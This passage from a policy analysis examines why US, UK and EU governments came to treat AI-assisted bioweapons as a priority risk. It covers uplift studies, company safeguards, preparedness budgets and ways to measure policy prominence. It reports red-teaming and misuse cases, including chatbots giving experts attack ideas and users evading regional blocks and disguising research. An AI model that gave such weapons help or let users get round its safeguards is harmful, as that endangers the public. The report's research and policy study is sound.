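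Some of the most criticised moves from government to AI companies came too late to explain anything about 2023. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (2025), in *Business Appointment Application*, advised on Sunak's paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the summit, later joined the company, and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* called this a blow to Britain's claims of independence in AI. Neither appointment is evidence that the prospect of such jobs affected ministers' judgement, though critics may fairly ask whether it does. In Washington, moving from an AI company into government has become harder. mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, a personal newsletter, recorded that the Anthropic researcher Collin Burns had been due to lead the US government's AI evaluation office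 but would no longer do so.

### Critics, and two replies to them

The most systematic criticism comes from scholars who study the AI safety community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies Haas's term "epistemic community" to the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk. It describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. It also argues that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations ensures the community's continued influence. The paper is good evidence that a network exists, but much weaker evidence of which government decisions the network changed.

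Other critics object to the AI safety community's resources or habits. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to propose that the field rely less on trust and reputation and instead produce documentation that outsiders can challenge. That would be difficult in biology, where fully documenting a dangerous answer could itself be dangerous. Amodei had a legitimate reason to keep his briefings private, but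 the public could not check them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worries more about who does the testing. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned that superficial checks might clear unsafe systems for military use, and said evaluation must be independent of industry partnerships. Her complaint does not imply that governments exaggerate biological risk, since an evaluator too close to the companies could just as easily play it down.

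One reply is that governments consulted these experts because they were right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly disputes the charge that talk of existential risk lets technology executives dominate policy. It argues that executives are prominent but not alone, and that companies in many markets push for self-regulation regardless of what the public is discussing. The same could be true of biological risk, since biosecurity specialists worried about easier access to dangerous knowledge long before Anthropic existed and might have raised concerns about AI without its help.

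A more modest reply is that officials had few other people to ask. In early 2023 they wanted advice within weeks, and much of the experience of probing large chatbots for dangerous abilities lay inside the companies that built them. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill notes complaints about the summit's narrow guest list but still gives Sunak credit for trying to lead. Relying on a few advisers affects the advice even if all of them are honest and competent. Specialists in labour markets or elections, for example, would probably have warned ministers about other risks.

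Both replies answer the charge that donors or companies captured policy. Neither is evidence against the view that politicians, companies and expert networks spread the concern, since a correct idea can also spread through a small network.

### What diffusion predicts

If politicians, companies and expert networks spread the concern, official texts in the three places should share phrases and lists, and should cluster around the dates of hearings, summits and publications. This should hold whatever laboratories or biodefence staff each government had. The European Union could then write biological risk into its documents almost as early as the United States, and Britain could rank it as high.

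The three governments might have acted at similar times because each was responding to the release of ChatGPT, without any contact between them. Shared wording is stronger evidence than timing that the concern spread, but it shows only where a sentence came from. A government that merely borrowed the concern might well spend little on it.

Changes of government also test the diffusion explanation. If the concern depended on the people who brought it, it should have weakened in Washington after January 2025, when Biden's advisers left and politicians hostile to their network gained influence. If it survived, defenders of the explanation have to argue that it had already become part of government routine, which comes close to conceding that institutions matter.

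China is an imperfect test of whether governments needed congressional fellows and American donors to take up the concern. Its government was far from Open Philanthropy's grants, yet *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* reports that China's five-tier classification of AI risks rates pathogen-design applications as either "major" or "especially major". That suggests the fellows and donors were not necessary. But China sent a delegation to Bletchley, and Chinese scientists have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the country was in contact with foreign experts.

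The main problem with explaining the concern by diffusion alone is that much of the network cared most about loss of control. If its members had simply passed on their own ranking, that risk should be at least as prominent as bioweapons in all three places. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety community's success with governments partly to its tests with quantifiable results and its proposals that fit into existing regulation. Amodei started with biology for much the same reason. Diffusion and readiness may therefore have worked in sequence. Advocates who wanted to persuade Washington would have chosen a danger that American security agencies already understood, and Brussels, which had no comparable agencies, would then have copied the American list.

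## The case that test results and incidents drove attention

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic may have taken up AI biological risk simply because researchers tested chatbots and the results looked bad. A minister who saw an alarming enough result would not need a biodefence agency or a well-connected adviser to start worrying. This would explain why the European Union, with little biodefence of its own, wrote the risk into law so soon after the United States acted on it, since officials in Brussels could read the published results as easily as those in Washington.

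If this is right, worrying results should have come before the policies, and reassuring ones should have cooled officials' interest.

### Two studies from January 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people with and without a chatbot, which the MIT classroom exercise had not done. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of experts played malicious non-state groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the chatbots of the day "did not measurably change" the risk. The teams used public versions, which sometimes refused to help, so people with an unrestricted model might have done better.

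OpenAI avoided much of this problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving participants a research version of GPT-4. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found "at most a mild uplift". On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI did not consider the differences conclusive. If they were real, the biologists gained more than the students, although officials at the time wrote mainly about lower barriers for beginners.

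Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, thought both studies had such extensive limits that they were more useful for planning better research than for settling the question. Their results are now dated, because companies have long since replaced the models they tested. RAND was less reassuring a year later. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes a 2025 RAND report as saying that models released in 2024 could "meaningfully contribute" to weapons development. This does not strictly conflict with RAND's earlier finding, since a chatbot can help somebody a good deal without adding much to what a search engine offers.

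### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Chatbots now do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The nonprofit SecureBio wrote 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on parts of the test, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent. But a person can memorise a driver's manual and still be unable to drive, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* puts it, so the nonprofit ran a trial in a real laboratory.

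*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

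The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence for or against uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

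Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they decided on only after the results were in. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, though it might have hurt slightly, and it almost certainly did not triple the chance of success. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps than people without it. They did best at growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

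In the chat transcripts, the chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which may explain why the gains were so uneven. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that answers often "looked plausible but were wrong", and a beginner has no way of telling. Participants who used the chatbots more did no better on the cell task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

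This study is the best evidence available on hands-on work, but it describes novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

The other large study of 2026 found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The essay *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with chatbots scored 28 percent, better than the experts but far below the models working alone. Most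 participants had evidently not learned to make full use of the chatbots, so uplift could grow even if the models stop improving.

In February 2026, an official could therefore choose either "no significant difference" or "four times more accurate" as the headline result. I think the two are compatible because chatbots are much better at supplying information than at supplying skill.

Other tests have covered more of the steps between asking a question and making an organism, though none covers them all. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots that can act on a computer might operate biological design tools for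 people who lack the training. Many of the seven models they tested chose a suitable tool about 80 percent of the time when the question was abstract. The models did worse on realistic scenarios, and most could not operate the tools fully consistently. The commercial models also often refused.

Developers are now asking whether releasing a model would add to what people can already get elsewhere. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which ten novices planned a hypothetical virus reconstruction with the company's Beam model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 on a 14-item checklist, and the Beam users 0.4. Reflection used these results to judge what releasing Beam would add. The test had no internet-only group, so it cannot measure uplift in the sense that governments usually mean.

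### Company safeguards and reported misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections known as AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so partly because its own trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon. They also note that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, of perhaps eight to ten people. Hindustan Times reports that scores on virology tests also influenced the companies' decisions. In these cases test results clearly led to action, but the companies, unlike the governments, had promised in advance to act on such results.

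Incidents have been harder to interpret. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on biosecurity experts whom AI companies had brought in to test their chatbots. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had given him ideas for an attack that he had not thought to ask about. The companies replied that the answers drew on public information and did not enable real harm. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises both sides. Relman had good reason not to name the pathogen or the company, but readers have to rely on his judgement of how useful the answers would have been.

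That July the Wall Street Journal reported that experts who reviewed real users' ChatGPT conversations thought some answers about weapons were accurate and simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not tell American law enforcement, and no US law required it to.

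Anthropic published the most detailed account of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on 10 September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological cases in the 154-page report. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts.

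These were cases of dual-use research, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons, and nobody has shown that the users intended harm. A scientist in a blocked country has an ordinary reason to hide her location, and perhaps to be vague about her project. Anthropic cautioned, in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, that it had chosen its most notable and novel cases and that they were not typical misuse. Five selected cases from one company are weak evidence of how common such use is. Still, like the ChatGPT conversations, they concern what outsiders tried to do rather than what testers could make a model do, and an intelligence service would reasonably give them more weight than a test score.

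### Which came first

The table sets the public evidence beside the main policy documents.

| Date | Evidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules | |
| June–July 2023 | MIT classroom exercise; Anthropic's summary for the Senate | Seven companies' voluntary commitments to the White House |
| October–November 2023 | | Biden's executive order; Bletchley summit |
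| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI studies | White paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology |
| April–August 2024 | | US framework for DNA orders; EU AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | Company trials and stricter safeguards | US AI Action Plan; EU code of practice |
| December 2025 | AISI finding on protocols | |
| February 2026 | Laboratory trial; computer-based study | |
| April–July 2026 | Press reports of dangerous answers | White House policy to stop high-risk research |
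| September 2026 | Anthropic's misuse report | |
| October–November 2026 | Reflection's trial | MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre; US rule on certified DNA suppliers |

Governments took up the risk before anyone had published a controlled test of it. When Biden signed his order, officials could have read about an hour-long classroom exercise and about toxic molecules, which are chemical rather than biological weapons. Some had also heard Anthropic's private briefings. The first trials with comparison groups came three months later. OpenAI introduced its study by saying that researchers and policymakers had already highlighted the danger, so policy interest helped to prompt that test.

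Reassuring results did not reduce that interest either. Within seven months of RAND's finding of no measurable change, the White House had issued its framework for DNA orders and the AI Act had entered into force with CBRN risks in its preamble. This is limited evidence, since EU negotiators had agreed on the Act before RAND's finding and governments rarely abandon a policy over one study. Officials did not pull back after the laboratory trial of February 2026 either, but by then they also had the computer-based study.

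Test results and incidents explain the attention better from 2025 onwards. Anthropic introduced new safeguards only weeks before the White House published its AI Action Plan, and by then both governments and companies were considering models that outscored virologists. The European code of practice appeared in the same month as the American plan, but drafting had begun in 2024. MI5's announcement came 33 days after Anthropic's misuse report. The report may have added urgency, but 33 days is hardly long enough to design a new centre. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had cut back some biodefence funding and oversight, as SFist noted in April 2026, while the public evidence was becoming more worrying.

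Evidence can move governments quickly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that policymakers tend to react to a single surprising release. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws pushed cyber risk to the top of the American AI agenda. SecureBio, which measures AI models' biological abilities, wants officials to prepare for a comparable moment in biology. It was therefore treating the decisive biological surprise as still to come about three years after governments began writing the risk into policy.

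### Private tests and precaution

Those who think test results and incidents drove attention can reply that officials knew more than the public did. Some officials did see private material in 2023, but it came from companies, because the government testing bodies did not yet exist. Steph Guerra, a biologist who worked at the White House and then at NIST, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the federal government's capacity to test models for national security weaknesses. That capacity could have shaped later decisions, but it cannot explain the order that came before it.

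Amodei had told the Senate only that AI models gave incomplete and unreliable help, and six months later OpenAI reported a mild, inconclusive gain. The two accounts seem to describe much the same models, which makes it less likely that officials in 2023 had seen far more dramatic results. Private tests by weapons laboratories might still have shown more, but outsiders cannot check.

Precaution is the more convincing reply. Officials can worry about a pandemic without proof of uplift, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2024, as Silicon Republic reported, that future systems might provide "sizable benefits to malicious actors". Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2026 trial suggests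 that an effect that large is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a government that waited for a trial to find one would be acting rather late.

Guerra writes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that nobody can easily test the whole path from a chatbot's answer to an attack, so analysts rely on snapshots of parts of it. "We cannot rule it out" may therefore remain true for years, whatever the next trial finds. Nor can anyone rule out AI systems escaping human control, or other severe dangers that nobody has observed. Precaution can justify treating bioweapons as a high priority, but officials who reasoned this way in 2023 still had to decide which of these dangers to test for first.

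## How prepared each government was in 2022

In 2023, officials in Washington, London and Brussels decided which AI dangers to test for first. They worked in institutions that earlier governments had created for other emergencies, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, foot-and-mouth disease and COVID-19. Judging whether those institutions explain the decision requires measuring them as they stood beforehand, so the natural cut-off is the end of December 2022.

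There is no agreed limit on what counts as biological preparedness. It includes a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, a laboratory that tests sick cattle, and an office that studies how terrorists might use anthrax. Their costs differ greatly. The office is probably the cheapest, but its staff would have been the most likely to notice that a chatbot could affect biological risk.

### The United States

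The American system grew out of the anthrax letters, which killed five people. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, which guaranteed that the government would buy vaccines and drugs against weapons agents, because these products have almost no private customers. Two years later it created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in the health department to pay companies to develop them. The Department of Homeland Security had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction and a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where scientists studied dangerous agents and worked on tracing attacks to their source. The Army had its own infectious disease institute on the same base. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories, including Livermore and Los Alamos, employed biologists as well as nuclear physicists and had some of the world's fastest computers.

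The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) lists $12.06 billion for biodefence in fiscal year 2022, spread over 16 departments and agencies. The health department had $8.24 billion, or 68 percent. The Defense Department had $1.32 billion and the foreign aid agency $1.16 billion. Homeland Security had $429 million, less than the Agriculture Department.

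Little of this money paid for people who study weapons. The same officials sorted the president's $11.27 billion request for 2023 by purpose, and more than half, $5.86 billion, was for preparedness, such as stockpiles. Threat awareness got $200 million and prevention $264 million. The line for tracing the source of an attack is blank, although the laboratory at Fort Detrick does that work. Its funding is presumably part of the $2.90 billion that officials could not assign to any purpose. They also left out classified spending, which probably includes much of the intelligence work on biological weapons. The total for threat awareness is therefore higher than $200 million, but nobody outside government can know by how much.

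The blank line is one sign that even the system's own managers found it hard to describe. In a defence law for fiscal year 2021, almost twenty years after the anthrax letters, Congress ordered the Office of Management and Budget to write a single definition of biodefence for all agencies and to submit one combined budget. The office complied, but conceded that its categories were dated, overlapped and did not match the way agencies budget. If a programme served several purposes, officials divided its money equally among them. If only part of a programme concerned biodefence, they estimated the percentage that did.

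The United States had a common biodefence plan, at least on paper. The law directs the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to write a national biodefence strategy together. The first Trump administration published one in 2018, which was the first attempt to coordinate all of the government's biodefence work, and the Biden administration updated it in October 2022 with lessons from the pandemic. At the end of the year the update was about ten weeks old, too recent to have changed much.

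On the military side, the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme had lost nearly a third of its budget to inflation in a dozen years, according to Roll Call's *Congress is weighing cuts to the Pentagon disease-fighting budget* (2021), and President Biden had proposed a further cut. Two former officials who had run this work thought it needed about twice as much money, according to AviationPros' *Congress Trims Funding for Pentagon 'Chem-Bio' Programs*. Former managers usually favour more money for their old programmes, but the decline fits Smith's account that the military never took biological weapons as seriously as bombs and missiles. In November 2021 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's first review of its whole biodefence effort, which was still unpublished at the end of 2022.

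The White House itself thought the US biodefence system, the world's largest, was much too small. In a March 2022 fact sheet, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, it asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years. That was $17.6 billion a year, more than the 16 departments and agencies already had in total for biodefence. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) separately estimated in its *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget* that vaccines, drugs and other medical products for emergencies would need $64.0 billion over five years. These figures are a request and an estimate, so they don't measure how prepared the country was.

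American law gave officials definite categories. Laboratories that hold listed agents and toxins must register with the government and accept inspection. By 2025 the list had 63 entries, or about 150 with the items under export control, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. An official can check in a minute whether an organism is on the list.

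The White House also had routines that do not appear in budgets. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a night in 2023 when he learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that the trigger for action was sustained spread from person to person. That routine belonged to a system built before ChatGPT, but it was for outbreaks, and Panjabi complains that nobody has agreed on equivalent triggers for AI.

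### The United Kingdom

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) described Britain's arrangements in one place for the first time. Ministers put total spending at "hundreds of millions of pounds" a year. They ranked a major outbreak of disease among the gravest risks to the country and placed a deliberate biological attack in the second rank, as unlikely but potentially very damaging. To assess risks, intelligence agencies gathered information on deliberate threats, while health and farming bodies did so for natural ones. The Cabinet Office then brought the assessments together, and government scientists worked on whatever was still unclear. A new danger had a clear route into this system, provided that somebody recognised it.

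A passage in Britain's 2018 strategy comes close to the later worry about chatbots. Ministers wrote that technology and the spread of scientific knowledge online could bring the necessary tools "within the reach of an increasing number of actors". In 2022, an official could have added AI to that sentence without changing its meaning. Few passages in the three governments' papers support the readiness explanation as well as this one. The American strategy of the same year also promised to impede the misuse of biotechnology, so the idea was not unique to Britain.

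The UK Government admitted that its efforts had not always been as well co-ordinated as they could have been. Its remedy was a board of senior officials that reported, through the security minister, to a committee of the National Security Council. The security minister was also responsible for counter-terrorism, whereas in the United States the health department held most of the money. This may have made it easier for the British government to see a biological problem as a security problem, although the reporting line is weak evidence of how ministers thought.

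The scientists who knew most about biological weapons worked at Porton Down in Wiltshire, the main site of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge University, notes that the government drew on Porton Down's research for its scientific positions under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Civilian departments used the laboratory too. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the aid ministry commissioned Dstl to study how the virus behaved, and Dstl scientists advised on how to work safely in treatment centres.

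Porton Down also had recent practice with a real attack. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, a few miles from the laboratory, and Dstl's scientists identified the nerve agent as a Novichok. Britain blamed Russia. *Protecting against future pandemics through partnership* (2023), by ADS, the trade body for British defence and security companies, calls the 2018 strategy partly a response to the attack. The strategy appeared only four months later, so the poisoning can hardly account for all of it. A nerve agent does not spread from person to person, so the response gave no practice in tracking an outbreak or making a vaccine. But defence scientists, police, health officials and ministers did have to work together on it, including the long decontamination. They had another occasion to work together in November 2021,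 when Dstl's explosives experts reached the scene of a terrorist bombing at Liverpool Women's Hospital within hours.

The main body on the health side, the UK Health Security Agency, was very new. It took over the health protection work of Public Health England, the pandemic's testing and tracing service and a centre that had analysed COVID-19 outbreaks, and in April 2022 it also absorbed the service that ran quarantine hotels. It was interested in weapons from early on. *Brief Readout* (2022), the notes of a meeting in April 2022, records its staff presenting their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, which they considered improbable but potentially catastrophic.

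The United Kingdom's legal duties were narrower and older. A schedule to the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lists pathogens and toxins, and the Health and Safety Executive and a counter-terrorism policing office oversee the laboratories that hold them.

The UK Government published its second strategy, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), in June 2023, after the cut-off. It is still useful evidence about 2022 because officials were already discussing the revision at the April 2022 meeting. Ministers divided the work into 15 outcomes, each with a named lead. They promised a dedicated minister, a co-ordinating unit in the Cabinet Office and a "Biothreats Radar" to bring warnings together. Officials put the radar into operation only in the year to July 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report, July 2025-July 2026*. Ministers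 also repeated an earlier judgement that a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030.

The 2023 strategy fits poorly with the readiness explanation. It appeared seven months after ChatGPT, when British biosecurity officials had good reason to be alert to new ways of making weapons. Yet its discussion of deliberate misuse attributes the risk to online information and the growing number of skilled researchers, and does not mention AI. A few lines later, it lists AI among the opportunities, as an industry that might develop better detectors and vaccines. Strategies take a long time to write, and this one may have been too far along to change. Even so, the British officials best placed to see biological threats were not the first to raise AI as one in print.

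### The European Union

The treaties give the European Union only a supporting role in public health and keep it out of national security, so its bodies that deal with biological threats mostly collect information, buy supplies and co-ordinate. The oldest specialised one is the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) in Stockholm, which has monitored infectious disease and advised governments since 2005 but cannot order a quarantine.

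COVID-19 showed how little the EU could buy or stockpile on its own account. In September 2021 the European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) as one of its departments, with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. HERA resembles BARDA more than Porton Down, because its job is to make sure that vaccines, drugs and equipment exist before an emergency. In July 2022 it named pathogens with pandemic potential, CBRN agents and antibiotic resistance as the three health threats it would prepare for first. The Commission was therefore already using the CBRN category before it appeared in the AI Act's preamble, and would have found it familiar even though the wording of the preamble's list is American.

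The Commission also had a scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, with laboratories in several countries and staff who studied AI. Its weapons-related work was mostly nuclear. In 2017 the Commission published an action plan on CBRN risks, asking each member state to appoint a co-ordinator and share more information. The plan did not create a European weapons laboratory. By the end of 2022, EU export controls on sensitive goods covered pathogens and toxins, and a regulation adopted that November required member states to report on their plans for serious health threats, including biological ones.

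In the European Union, expertise on biological weapons stayed with the member states. France had a military CBRN centre south of Paris and a maximum-security laboratory in Lyon. Germany had an armed forces institute of microbiology in Munich and a centre for biological threats within the Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency. Commission officials could invite these scientists to meetings but could not assign them work. The same division appeared at a conference on the biological weapons treaty in Geneva in late 2022, where Canada's *International Activities of Global Partnership Member Countries related to Article X* (2022), a paper on the biosecurity work of a group of donor countries, listed the European Union and eleven of its member states as separate co-sponsors.

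### The figures side by side

The amounts below are the closest available to the end of 2022. The amounts per person use populations of about 333 million for the United States, 68 million for the United Kingdom and 447 million for the European Union.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union's own bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $12.1 billion | More than £1.5 billion | About €1 billion |
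| Per head | About $36 | About £22 ($28) | About €2 |
| What the sum covers | 16 departments and agencies, including pandemic and farm work and foreign aid; no classified or COVID-19 emergency money | Biological security across government, as stated in June 2023, with no breakdown | HERA only, a six-year plan averaged by year |
| Laboratories with weapons expertise | Fort Detrick (Army and Homeland Security); Energy Department laboratories | Porton Down | None; national laboratories in France, Germany and elsewhere |
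| Legal lists | Registered agents and toxins; export controls | Schedule to the 2001 Act; export controls | Export controls |
| Plan in force | Biodefence strategy of October 2022 | Biological security strategy of 2018 | CBRN action plan of 2017 |

These sums are not directly comparable. The American figure includes some spending on the winter wave of COVID-19, and about $3 of the $36 is foreign aid. The British figure comes from the UK Government's *Dowden*, a press release that accompanied the 2023 strategy. Five years earlier, ministers had spoken of hundreds of millions, which means less than £15 a head. Some of the increase may be new money and some may come from a wider definition, but outsiders cannot tell how much without a breakdown. CSER, the Cambridge centre, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) praised the sum when it was announced. Environment Secretary Steve Reed,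 whose party was in opposition at that time, later spoke of "years of chronic underfunding" in a UK Government press release announcing money for animal disease laboratories.

The European figure is the least comparable because it leaves out the ECDC, research grants and all 27 national budgets. Adding the national budgets would raise it a great deal, but would also include money that the Commission does not control.

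The table leaves out the number of government scientists cleared to see secret material on biological weapons, because governments do not publish it. This is a serious omission, since a dozen such people in the right office might matter more to how a government handles AI than a billion dollars' worth of vaccine.

### How the order changes

The United States spent more than six times as much as the United Kingdom in total, but only about 1.3 times as much per head. A modest change in what either government counts could erase the per-head difference. The size explanation therefore depends on whether total spending or spending per head matters. Spending per head is closer to a measure of how much a government cares about biology relative to its means.

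Britain's system was more concentrated than America's only in its expertise on biological weapons. Most of that expertise was at Porton Down, while American expertise was divided among the Army, Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the FBI. Broader responsibility for biological security was spread across many bodies in both countries. The board that oversaw Britain's 2018 strategy had 14 sets of representatives, against 16 departments and agencies in the American budget, and nine bodies share the leadership of the 15 outcomes in Britain's 2023 strategy. By money, the American system even looks fairly concentrated, with two-thirds in one department. Weapons expertise is the more relevant measure, and Britain comes first on it, because AI testers would need that expertise more than vaccine contracts.

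Britain again ranks first for how close its weapons scientists were to AI specialists, though this ranking is less certain. Dstl's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021-2022* (2022) lists chemical, biological and radiological defence and "AI & Data Science" among the agency's 22 areas of expertise. Both groups worked under the same chief executive and drew on the same defence research programme, worth £1.7 billion over four years. Dstl had just opened a site in Newcastle next to a national data centre, partly to recruit AI specialists, and 71 people had joined it on loan from other parts of government and elsewhere.

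None of that proves that the biologists and the AI specialists ever met, although sharing an employer would have made it easier for them to work together. The report's main example of AI is a military exercise on surveillance in cities, and Dstl listed AI, autonomy, cyber, space and weapons as the areas it was expanding, but not biological defence.

The American equivalent was the Energy Department, whose laboratories had the biologists, computers and security clearances. But the department received only $51 million for biodefence in 2022, less than half of one percent of the total. The Commerce Department received $4 million, one of the smallest amounts of any department. Although the United States had the most expertise of the three governments, almost none of it was in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency where the government would put its AI testers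 a year later.

AI specialists at the Joint Research Centre advised the Commission, which tied AI research to lawmaking more closely than one might expect. But the Union had few people who could judge a chatbot's answer about a biological weapon, so it probably also ranked last of the three in how closely its experts worked with policymakers.

So the inventory does not settle whether the United States or the United Kingdom was better prepared, and an explanation that relies on a large difference between them is weak even before considering the evidence on policy. The gap between the European Union and the other two is much harder to attribute to how preparedness is defined. In January 2023, the American and British governments could ask their own weapons scientists a question about AI, while the European Commission had to ask scientists who worked for someone else.

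## How to measure the prominence of an AI risk in policy

Researchers need to choose a measure of prominence before they look at the results, because different measures rank the three governments differently. Counting documents that mention AI and bioweapons would probably put the United States first, because its government publishes so much. Counting legal duties on AI companies would put the European Union first, and counting government scientists who test chatbots for dangerous knowledge might put the United Kingdom first.

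### What officials write, spend and do

The easiest method is to count words. A program can search thousands of documents for "CBRN" or "biological weapon" and plot the results by year, which shows fairly well when officials began to write about a subject. But word counts don't distinguish warnings about a technology from promotion of it. The British biosecurity strategy of 2023 presented AI only as an opportunity, yet a search for AI in biosecurity documents would still count it. Counts can also mislead because officials use several names for the danger, such as "dual-use research", and because words tend to appear more often in longer documents.

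Reading and labelling individual passages avoids some of these mistakes. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers read each document line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk it concerned, the kind of governance it proposed, or both. An editor then checked samples. This takes far longer than a word search, so researchers can cover fewer documents.

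Official lists of risks are closer to a ranking. CBRN is one of only four risks in the EU code of practice, which is good evidence that the drafters took it seriously. The order within a list is much weaker evidence. Biology comes second in the standard phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", and officials may have copied the whole list from another government. Headings can also hide a risk. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracts 314 categories of risk from 16 company policies and eight EU, American and Chinese government policies, and groups them under four headings: system and operational, content safety, societal, and legal and rights risks. None of the four is about weapons, so the headings alone don't show that governments worried about weapons.

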